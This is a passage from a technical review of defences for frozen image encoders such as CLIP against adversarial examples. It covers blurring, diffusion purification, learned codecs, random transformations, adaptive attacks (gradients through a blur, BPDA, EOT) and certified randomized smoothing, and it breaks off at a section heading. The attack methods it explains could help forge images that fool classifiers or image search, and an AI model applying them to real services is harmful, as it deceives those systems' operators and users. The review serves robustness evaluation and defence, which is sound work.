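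The attackers in these tests ignored the defences, and the accuracy figures for the larger budget are clearly too high. On CIFAR-10, Brahma and Biswas report 77.8% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255 and 10 steps, but only 46.3% with a budget of 1/255 and 100 steps. An attacker allowed to change a pixel by 4 levels may also change it by 1, so the true accuracy at 4/255 can't be higher than 46.3%. The larger-budget attack probably pushed the embeddings further from their usual positions, which made it easier to detect, and an attacker who knew this could stop earlier.

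### What "training-free" leaves out

Some of these defences depend on another trained model. They also differ in how much access to the encoder the defender needs.

| Defence | Other trained model | Access to the encoder | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | none | none | negligible |
| ZeroPur | none | gradients | not reported |
| DiffPure | image diffusion model | none | about 2.2 s |
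| DiffCAP | image diffusion model | embeddings | about 1.1 s |
| CLIPure, neutral caption | matching text encoder | embeddings | 0.0004 s, including classification |
| Test-time counterattack | none | gradients | 0.100 s |
| Brahma and Biswas | none | embeddings | 0.102 s |

The times come from different graphics cards and picture sizes, so only the large differences mean much.

Blurring needs neither a diffusion model nor a text encoder, so it avoids two restrictions on purification. A diffusion model has to suit the pictures it cleans. One trained on everyday photographs may invent the wrong details in an X-ray, and training a new one loses much of the benefit of not retraining the encoder. CLIPure can use the text encoder that comes with CLIP, but it can't protect an encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone and has no matching text encoder.

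### Purification in semantic communication

In *Asymmetric Diffusion Based Channel-Adaptive Secure Wireless Semantic Communications*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2023) split diffusion purification between the two ends of a radio link. The sender adds noise to the picture before encoding it, and a diffusion model at the receiver removes the noise after decoding. The link also adds noise, so the receiver takes more steps to remove noise than the sender takes to add it. Another network, trained by trial and error, chooses both step counts based on the quality of the link.

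The tests of DiffuSeC used CIFAR-10 images and PGD attacks with a budget of 8/256. A separate classifier then classified the output images. Without a defence, its accuracy was 95.3% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. With DiffuSeC, it reached 91.1% on clean images and 88.0% on attacked ones over a good link. When noise on the link was four times as strong as the signal, accuracy on attacked images fell to 73.9%, below the 80.8% of a rival system with adversarial training.

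DiffuSeC doesn't retrain the classifier, but Ren and colleagues trained everything else, including the codec, the diffusion model and the network that chooses the steps. They report no test against an attacker who adapted to any of these components. The design also relies on the sender to add the noise. A malicious device could skip this step, although the receiver could add noise after decoding instead.

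*SecDiff* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a training-free defence by attaching a pretrained diffusion model to an existing codec, but it deals with interference on the radio link, not altered pictures.

When someone jams part of the frequency band, SecDiff detects and ignores frequencies with abnormal power. Its diffusion model then fills in the missing content to match the signal that did arrive. On 300 face images with a fifth of the frequencies jammed, pixel-level quality rose from 25.1 to 26.8 dB. A measure of how different the images look to people improved much more, falling from 0.29 to 0.13. The faces therefore look far more natural, but their pixels are only slightly closer to the original, so the model may have added details that were not there. Decoding took 3.4 seconds instead of 0.3.

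An attacker can also imitate the reference signals the receiver uses to measure how the radio channel distorts transmissions. SecDiff counters this by alternating between estimating the picture and estimating the channel. It recovered 74% of pictures at 20 dB or better, taking about 6 seconds each, while the plain codec recovered no pictures.

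## When does an attacker who knows the transformation defeat it?

An attacker who knows the transformation can attack a fixed blur and an encoder together almost as easily as the encoder alone. In the closest published test, blurring gave almost no protection against this attack. Diffusion purification and some kinds of learned compression resist such attacks better, although careful retests have lowered their scores considerably.

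Blurring is easy to include because it is only a weighted average. Write B for the blur, h for the encoder and L for the attacker's loss. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x L\big(h(Bx)\big)=B^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(h(z)\big)\Big|_{z=Bx}$$

The attacker computes the usual gradient at the blurred picture z, then multiplies it by Bᵀ. For a symmetric kernel this means blurring the gradient, apart from small differences at the picture's edges. Two extra blurs per step take almost no time compared with running the encoder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that taking gradients through a smooth preprocessing step is often enough to defeat it. The 2019 image-search attack worked this way, and the later zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent it.

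### How many patterns survive a blur?

Blurring does narrow the attacker's choices. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which one can also describe as the heights of 150,528 waves. A Gaussian blur leaves a wave at more than half its height if the wave's frequency is below about 0.19/σ cycles per pixel. The share of waves that meet this condition is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2\pi\sigma^2}\approx\frac{0.11}{\sigma^2}$$

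| Blur | Share of waves above half height | Number of waves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 150,528 |
| σ = 1 | 11% | about 16,600 |
| σ = 3, cut off at 9×9 pixels | 2.1% | about 3,100 |
| σ = 3, full width | 1.2% | about 1,800 |

An embedding usually has only a few hundred numbers. In the linear approximation, matching a chosen embedding of 400 numbers means solving 400 equations, and even the widest blur here leaves the attacker about 1,800 strong patterns to combine. A picture with the chosen embedding will therefore usually exist, but the change needed to produce it may exceed the perturbation budget.

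To roughly estimate how much of an attack survives the blur, suppose the encoder is linear and equally sensitive to all frequencies, and the attacker has an L2 budget. An oblivious attacker spreads the change evenly over the frequencies, so the fraction of the embedding shift that survives is the blur's average gain, 1/(2πσ²). An adaptive attacker concentrates the change on frequencies that the blur lets through, so the fraction is 1/(2σ√π).

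| Blur | Shift left, oblivious attacker | Shift left, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 16% | 28% |
| σ = 3 | 1.8% | 9.4% |

Knowing about the blur thus multiplies the surviving shift by about 1.77σ, so an adaptive attacker's advantage grows with the blur's width. Even so, at σ = 3 the adaptive attacker would need more than ten times the budget to achieve the original shift. Attackers often need only a fraction of their budget when there is no blur, however, so this increase may not stop them. *Feature Squeezing* reports attacks that fooled ImageNet classifiers with changes of about 1/255. The model also understates the danger for encoders that respond mainly to coarse patterns, because blurring preserves those patterns.

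Limiting the attacker's choices more severely has not been enough either. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) trained a defence that keeps only the strongest patterns in each image patch, drops many of those at random and reduces the rest to their signs. It beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against standard attacks, but an attack the researchers designed for it reduced its accuracy to slightly below that of adversarial training.

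### Attacks on blurred pictures

*Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (Lo and Patel, 2021) contains the most direct test of blurring. Lo and Patel attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier through several transformations with a budget of 8/255. Halftoning is Floyd–Steinberg dithering with two levels per colour. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Transformation | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
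| None | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian blur | 90.2 | 0.20 |
| Non-local means | 88.7 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 90.1 | 2.97 |
| Rounding to 1 bit | 78.9 | 15.26 |
| Halftoning | 88.6 | 9.53 |

The blur protected only about one image in 500. It was strong for images 32 pixels wide (σ = 1.5, 5×5 kernel), leaving only about 200 of their 3,072 frequency components above half their original amplitude. Those components were enough for the attacker, who took only five steps. Lo and Patel had to approximate the gradients for the last three transformations, so the higher scores for those transformations may partly reflect a weak attack.

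The classifier in this test recognised 90% of the blurry thumbnails, so it had probably seen blurred pictures in training, and the test isn't quite the same as blurring in front of a frozen encoder. But the attacker has exact gradients in both cases, and nothing in the results suggests that a frozen encoder would resist. Blurring didn't help an adversarially trained classifier either, lowering its accuracy from 83.3% to 76.0% on clean pictures and from 51.2% to 44.6% on attacked ones.

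A larger budget can make up for a blur even when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) attacked networks that estimate distances from a single photograph, making the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther away. With a budget of 0.002 of the brightness range (about 0.5/255), the estimated distances were within about 3% of the attacker's target. Blurring the altered photographs disrupted the attack, but raising the budget to 0.02 brought the error back to about 3%.

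The larger change was still very hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of pictures. Twenty of the pairs contained a picture attacked with the 0.02 budget, and participants spotted one of these on average. An attacker who had included the blur in the optimisation would probably have needed less than a tenfold increase.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Other transformations, such as rounding, don't have a useful gradient. An attack that follows gradients then stops working, although pictures that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three forms:

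- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because of rounding.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because a defence runs a network many times in a row.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, which ZeroPur and DiffCAP later used to test their own defences. BPDA can use any smooth substitute for the transformation when computing gradients. The simplest choice is to treat the transformation as if it did nothing, so that the output rises exactly as much as the input and the slope is one. Rounding has the same slope on average. Rounding to eight levels, for example, produces a staircase with steps 36 brightness levels wide and 36 high, so its slope is zero almost everywhere but averages one across a whole step. Individual gradients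 are therefore inaccurate, but Athalye and colleagues found that the errors average out over many iterations of the attack.

For random defences they used EOT, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

When the transformation is random, an attacker can find a change to the image that fools the classifier under most versions of it, without knowing which version the defender will use. If the transformation involves a long chain of calculations, the attacker can sometimes search over a different set of variables whose gradients behave better.

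Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

Two of the six were the input transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues and the random resizing of Xie and colleagues. The strongest input transformation had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests but fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo, Rana and colleagues had considered. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tested, and they had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 8/255, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all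 ten runs.

BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, an early purification method that uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the originally reported 46% to 9%. It only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a related method for handwritten digits, which kept 55% accuracy.

BPDA can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, since an attack may fail because its substitute for the transformation was poor. The same doubt applies to the adaptive tests of dithering and codec refinement.

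### Does randomness help?

In most cases, randomness doesn't force attackers to average. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* when they repeated five earlier attacks without averaging. The table gives attack success rates, with the number of gradients computed per picture in brackets.

| Defence | With averaging | Without averaging |
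|---|---|---|
| Guo, Rana and colleagues' transformations | 100% (30,000) | 99.0% (1,000) |
| Random resizing | 100% (30,000) | 100% (200) |
| Randomly dropping activations | 100% (5,000) | 100% (500) |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 100% (100,000) | 98.4% (40,000) |
| Roth and colleagues' detector | 100% (4,000) | 96.1% (4,000) |

The attack that Xie and colleagues had considered impossible thus needed only 200 gradients. Gao and colleagues explain that the defense makes a new random draw at each step of an attack with many small steps, so the attack averages over the draws anyway. An ordinary 50-step attack succeeded every time against a defense that rotated ImageNet pictures by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way.

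Stronger randomness slows attackers down. With noise of half the brightness range, a targeted attack succeeded on 34.8% of pictures after 1,000 steps without averaging, and on 40.3% after 100 steps that each averaged gradients over ten noise draws, which used the same total number of gradients. But this experiment used classifiers trained on noisy pictures, and an ordinary network can hardly recognise anything through that much noise.

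Gao and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general. If a network gives the same output for every random version of a picture, an attacker can ignore the randomness. If the output varies, the attack becomes harder, but the network also makes more mistakes on clean pictures. They show this in a model with two classes and one measurement. The measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier chooses the class from the measurement's sign. The defence adds a random amount that averages 1, and the attacker can move the measurement a fixed distance.

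The figures below come from their formulas, assuming the added amount also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the measurement by 0.5.

| Classifier | Right on clean data | Share of those still right after the attack | Right after the attack, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
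| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Overall, the random defence gets fewer attacked cases right than no defence, although it helps by the measure papers often report, shown in the middle column. Adjusting the classifier and voting over many draws restore clean accuracy but remove the apparent benefit. The numbers would differ for real images, but Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned networks on randomly transformed images. Accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%.

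A very small loss of clean accuracy under random crops or flips is a warning sign for a frozen encoder. It means the encoder is largely insensitive to these transformations, so an adaptive attacker can probably find one change that works for all of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

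### Retests of diffusion purification

DiffPure uses a diffusion model to remove noise over many random steps. To compute an exact gradient, an attacker has to work back through all of them, and storing every intermediate calculation takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. The DiffPure paper therefore used an approximate gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 70.6% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

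Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, repeated the test with exact gradients. Their method saves only the picture and the noise at each step, then recalculates one step at a time during the backward pass, which takes longer but needs little memory. Accuracy fell to 42.8%, and to 35.3% for a version of the defence with a different diffusion model. When they checked an earlier attack with a less direct objective in the same way, accuracy was 61.6% and 67.7%, respectively.

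These scores come from averaging the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each picture. For the original version, averaging raised accuracy on clean pictures from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered it on attacked ones from 45.7% to 42.8%, which is the trade-off Gao and colleagues describe.

Other work reports a drop of roughly the same size. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 45.8%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a newer purification method, warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. It instead uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 random draws per step. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against adaptive attackers with BPDA rather than exact gradients, so its scores could fall similarly under exact gradients.

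Still, 43% is far more than the 0.2% that blurring kept in Lo and Patel's test at the same budget. The two tests used different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Diffusion purification gives some protection against an attacker who knows about it, though much less than its early results suggested.

### Have CLIP's test-time defences had the same scrutiny?

There is much less evidence for defences that correct CLIP's input or embedding at inference. Test-time counterattack is a good candidate for retesting, because an attacker with the same encoder can simulate the defender's change to the image (Xing and colleagues used a budget of 4/255) and search for images that CLIP still misclassifies after that change.

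*ATAC* (2025) reports a test of this kind. It proposes a rival defence that compares how an image's embedding drifts under several transformations and applies a correction if the drifts point in similar directions. The paper includes adaptive attacks on both defences across six image datasets. One attack on the new defence aligns the drifts to trigger the correction, while also searching for an image that the correction causes CLIP to misclassify. Attackers can imitate the signs that trigger a defence like this, and DiffCAP's stopping rule may have the same weakness. Developers rarely test their own defences as harshly as others do, so an outside group should repeat these attacks.

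Rankings of CLIP defences were still unsettled in 2026. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which proposes another CLIP defence, test-time counterattack kept 35.8% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures and 18.4% on CIFAR-10, while another method, R-TPT, kept 60.0% and 82.1%. The paper's own method scored slightly higher than R-TPT on ImageNet, at 60.7%, but far lower on CIFAR-10, at 53.7%. The table gives only one attacked score per defence and dataset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each defence loses when an attacker prepares for it. CLIP's test-time defences seem to lack an independent test comparable to the one Du, Hill and Cai gave DiffPure.

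### Can a codec clean a picture?

A learned codec can also clean images before classification if it discards the attacker's pattern and keeps the content. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* tested this on ten easy ImageNet classes with a budget of 8/255. When attackers didn't know about the codec, an ordinary classifier kept 96–98% accuracy with JPEG or either of two learned codecs. When attackers took gradients through the codec, accuracy fell to 20–28%, compared with 4% without a defence.

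*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of the robustness gained by repeating JPEG compression came from poor gradients. The same group had earlier reported accuracy above 90% after five rounds of JPEG, even though the attacker took gradients through all five. That result was suspicious because later rounds usually change a picture much less than the first and can't remove much more of an attack. In the follow-up, accuracy dropped sharply when the attack targeted fewer rounds than the defender used.

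The follow-up paper tested more codecs on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attackers used exact gradients and also BPDA with two substitutes, the identity function and a small network trained to imitate the codec. The table gives accuracy in percent under the most effective attack on each codec, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps.

| Codec | Clean | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
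| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.24 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 |

The oblivious column would be a poor guide to choosing a codec. JPEG comes first there and second to last against an adaptive attacker.

The results for Hyperprior show how misleading a single attack can be. An attack that used exact gradients for 400 steps left its accuracy at 79%, about the same as on clean pictures. Räber and colleagues then replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers and got almost the same result, so the real gradient was useless to the attacker. Using the imitation network's gradient instead reduced accuracy to almost zero.

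#### Why realistic codecs resist better

CRDR has an adjustable level of realism, meaning how closely its rebuilt pictures, as a group, resemble natural photographs. Distortion is the distance between a rebuilt picture and its original. If compression has removed the texture of a tree's leaves, a codec with low distortion may return a smooth green area, while a realistic one generates plausible leaves.

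Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism might help. Invented detail may cover what remains of the attacker's pattern, and the classifier makes fewer mistakes on natural-looking pictures than on ones with unfamiliar artefacts. The second reason also applies to clean pictures, where high realism raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Under an attack with a budget of 4/255 and 400 steps, the realistic version kept 19.2% accuracy and the less realistic one 7.7%. These are 31% and 17% of their clean accuracies, so realism still helps, but by a smaller ratio.

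They tested whether realism defends only by hiding the gradient. Exact gradients were usually the best or nearly the best attack on CRDR, unlike on Hyperprior, and the attacker's loss was no more erratic at high realism than at low. But at both settings the loss was about six times as erratic as for the classifier alone, so the codec probably makes gradients somewhat worse regardless of realism. At 16/255, the imitation network sometimes beat the exact gradients, which also suggests that the codec makes them worse.

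More attack steps also reduced the benefit. At 8/255, the realistic version's accuracy fell from 24.4% after ten steps to 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400, and it was still falling. On clean pictures, the realistic version's accuracy is nearly 20 points lower than the classifier's accuracy alone, which is about 80%. When Räber and colleagues added the codec to 11 adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy fell for all of them.

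They present realism as an obstacle that future attacks may overcome. Their small attack on a diffusion defence, whose outputs are also realistic, reduced its accuracy to about 20% at 8/255. The codec's clearest advantage is speed. It processed 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds, while the diffusion defence took over an hour.

### When is an oblivious test informative?

An oblivious test is appropriate if the attacker can't adapt. For example, when a company adds a blur today to search an archive of old uploads, attackers can no longer revise the forgeries already in it. Some of those forgeries may still work, because methods for making forgeries that withstand a mild blur have been public since 2019.

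Secrecy helps less with blurring. The only secret is the width of the blur, and a pattern coarse enough to survive a wide blur also survives every narrower one, so the attacker can prepare for the widest blur the service could tolerate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about software that scans files, where attackers can often guess the preprocessing because there are few common choices. The paper proposes scrambling the input with a secret encryption key instead, but an image encoder would have to be retrained to read scrambled pictures. Secrecy may help quilting more, since quilting rebuilds pictures from a private store of patches that an attacker would have to guess.

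Gao and colleagues expect random transformations to hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries and doesn't know which transformations the service uses. With more queries, the attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them offline, unless the operator keeps changing them.

Keeping the encoder private would deny the attacker exact gradients, but anyone can download DINOv2 or CLIP. Jia and colleagues also fooled commercial models with forgeries built using open encoders. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can query it. They also reject limits on computing time, since a defence isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

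### What does a credible test include?

The tester should specify the defence, its settings, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows before designing an attack for that defence. For blurring, the attack should use exact gradients through the blur that the operator will use. If a transformation has no useful gradients, the tester should try several substitutes, as Hyperprior shows, and run the attack until more steps make no difference.

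Scores should count a picture as correct only if every attack fails on it. If one attack succeeds on 40 pictures out of 100 and another succeeds on a different 40, accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but 20% against an attacker who can choose between them for each picture.

Tests of a random defence need to average over its runs when scoring it, as well as when attacking it. Suppose a defence misreads a certain attacked picture in 10% of runs. If the tester tries the picture up to 20 times and stops at the first mistake, the attack has an 88% chance of appearing to succeed, although a majority vote over many runs would almost always give the right answer. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore judges a random defence by its average output, over enough runs for the average to settle. Du, Hill and Cai save the finished adversarial pictures and check them with many new runs.

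Some results suggest that the attack has failed for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Unlimited changes to the picture don't bring accuracy to zero.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

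Hyperprior failed the second check badly. Its accuracy was 27% against the oblivious attacker but 79% against one with exact gradients. A tester who had run only the exact-gradient attack, which looks stronger, would have ranked Hyperprior as the best defence in the table.

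## Can a defence without retraining carry a guarantee?

A defence without retraining can carry a guarantee, but so far only against changes much smaller than those in most of the attacks above. The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise added. It is easy to confuse with blurring, which also takes averages with Gaussian weights, but of pixels.

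A defence without retraining can carry a guarantee if it averages the encoder's output over noisy copies of the image. Whatever the network, this average can change only gradually as the image changes, so a proof can cover every attack up to a stated size, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. Blurring the image gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit how strongly the encoder responds to the coarse patterns that survive.

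### The certified radius

Let f be a classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 norm below R can alter its answer, where

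$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is the probability that f returns the most common class for a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it returns the second most common class. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point.

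Suppose σ is 0.5 (half the brightness range), and f returns "cat" for 90% of noisy copies and "dog" for 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f gives the same answers wherever they overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that still answers "cat" for 90% of the original cloud. It divides the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change with a norm of 0.5 leaves 61% of the answers as "cat", and a change with a norm of 0.64 reduces them to half. They also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

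A receiver has only the picture that arrived, but the clean picture's distance from it equals the size of the attacker's change. If the radius around the received picture is 0.64 and the change was smaller than that, the clean picture would have produced the same answer.

### How much does a radius of 0.64 cover?

The certified radius is only about 5% of 12.2, the L2 norm of a change of 8 levels (8/255) to every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture. It would cover a change of 8 levels to about 400 of the values, but not a change of one level to every value, which has a norm of 1.5. At this picture size, the typical change in the 2019 image-search forgeries made without a size penalty would have a norm of about 52.

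More noise gives a larger radius if f still recognises the pictures, but sampling limits the radius at each noise level. Cohen and colleagues couldn't compute p_A exactly, so they estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy gives the same class, this method can't certify more than about 3.8σ. Covering a norm of 12.2 would therefore take a σ more than three times the full brightness range.

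Larger pictures don't solve the problem. They tolerate more noise, so the radius can grow, but the L2 norm of an 8/255 change also grows in proportion to the picture's width.

### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier rarely recognises pictures with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoising network in front of it. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be the denoiser and the classifier together. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added at a known strength, whereas purification relies on removing the attacker's pattern.

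Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised it from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the defender had no access to the classifier's internals. Classifiers trained on noisy pictures had reached 49% in 2019. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services. They had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level.

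*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided even that training by combining a public diffusion model with a public classifier. The method selects the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and runs the denoiser once. Running the full diffusion process gave sharper pictures but often added false details that misled the classifier.

The table gives their ImageNet results in percent. The classifier alone had an accuracy of 88.6%.

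| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros occur because sampling 10,000 copies limits the certifiable radius to about 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 3, about a quarter of 12.2, would lower clean accuracy by nearly 29 points and provide a guarantee for only 13% of pictures.

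*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later reached 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, but with classifiers trained to be robust. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still used the diffusion model and classifier from the 2022 experiment and compared its results with that method's. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reported higher figures, certifying 81.3% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 64.0% at 1.0. However, it used only 50 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 and trained extra modules around the frozen encoder, so these figures don't show that the method itself has improved that much.

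### What can one promise about an embedding?

A guarantee for embeddings has to bound how far the embedding can move. It can't rely on a majority vote, because every noisy copy of the image gives a slightly different embedding.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns its centre. Suppose a ball of radius r around that centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any attack of a given size. The altered picture's own smallest ball then has a radius of at most r and also contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls overlap and their centres are at most 2r apart.

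In practice, finding the best centre is hard, and using an approximate one raises the limit to 3r. For cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), the limit rises to about 10r because this distance obeys only a weaker form of the triangle inequality. To guarantee a similarity of at least 0.5 after an attack of size σ, about 87% of the noisy embeddings would then need a similarity of 0.95 or more to the centre.

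This method also works when the output is a picture, so it could in principle protect a codec. Kumar and Goldstein certified small autoencoders for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but they had trained these autoencoders on noisy pictures. A good frozen codec would reproduce the added noise, and removing it with a denoiser would also remove some fine detail.

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) average the embeddings and prove that the average can move by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of change in the picture, or about 0.8 when σ is 1. At that σ, if the average embedding is 0.3 away from the point where the nearest class would change, the picture has a certified radius of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

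The published formula for that distance seems to contain an error. It divides by the square of the distance between the two class averages instead of the distance itself. For class averages 0.6 apart and an embedding exactly on one of them, the true distance to the boundary is 0.3, but the formula gives 0.5. This would raise the certified radius from 0.38 to 0.63, making the guarantee false.

#### A guarantee for CLIP's similarity scores

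Xia and colleagues also average embeddings, but their guarantee is about cosine similarity. Let m be the average similarity between a clean picture's embedding and those of its noisy copies. After any change with an L2 norm up to ε, the similarity between the averaged embedding h̄ of the altered picture x′ and the clean embedding is at least

$$\cos\big(\bar{h}(x'),h(x)\big)\ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+m}{2}\right)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

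With m = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.57. The guaranteed similarity falls to 0.5 when the change reaches about 0.30.

The experiments used three frozen encoders and 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. Each encoder had a small denoiser in front of it and another network to correct its output, both trained to make the embeddings more stable under noise. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5, where a picture counts as certified if its guaranteed similarity is above 0.5.

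| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Certified at 0.25, alone | Certified at 0.25, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.6% | 94.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 5.6% | 98.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.1% | 74.0% |

The operator has to train these networks separately for each encoder, and without them there is almost no guarantee.

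A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 to the carrier also does little to stop a targeted forgery. If the carrier and target embeddings are at right angles, an embedding 60 degrees from the carrier can be only 30 degrees from the target. That is a similarity of 0.87, higher than the 0.78 left after blurring in the 2022 demonstration. If the clean carrier and target pictures have a similarity of 0.3, the forgery's similarity to the target can reach 0.98 under the same guarantee.

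The actual protection extends beyond the proved radius, but not as far as a norm of 12.2. When Xia and colleagues attacked the protected CLIP encoder with full access, similarity to the clean embedding stayed above 0.5 for 98% of pictures at a norm of 2, 58% at 4 and 5% at 8.

#### Certificates for search results

A search service needs the right result to stay at the top. This depends on its lead over the next result as well as on the stability of the embedding. If a₁ and a₂ are the picture's similarities to the best and second-best captions, and ρ is the similarity between the captions, the embedding can't switch to the second caption while its similarity to the clean one stays above

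$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

If an image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.20 to two captions, and the captions have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, γ is 0.989. Certifying a radius of 0.125 with σ = 0.25 would then require an average similarity m of about 0.998 under noise.

In the ImageNet test at this noise level, the average radius for CLIP with the added networks implies an m of only about 0.92. Yet Xia and colleagues report certified top results for 20% of pictures in a caption-search test with the same encoder, noise and radius. That test's pictures and captions may be unusually favourable, but 20% looks too high for their formula. Someone should check the result before a search service relies on it.

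### How much computation does a certificate take?

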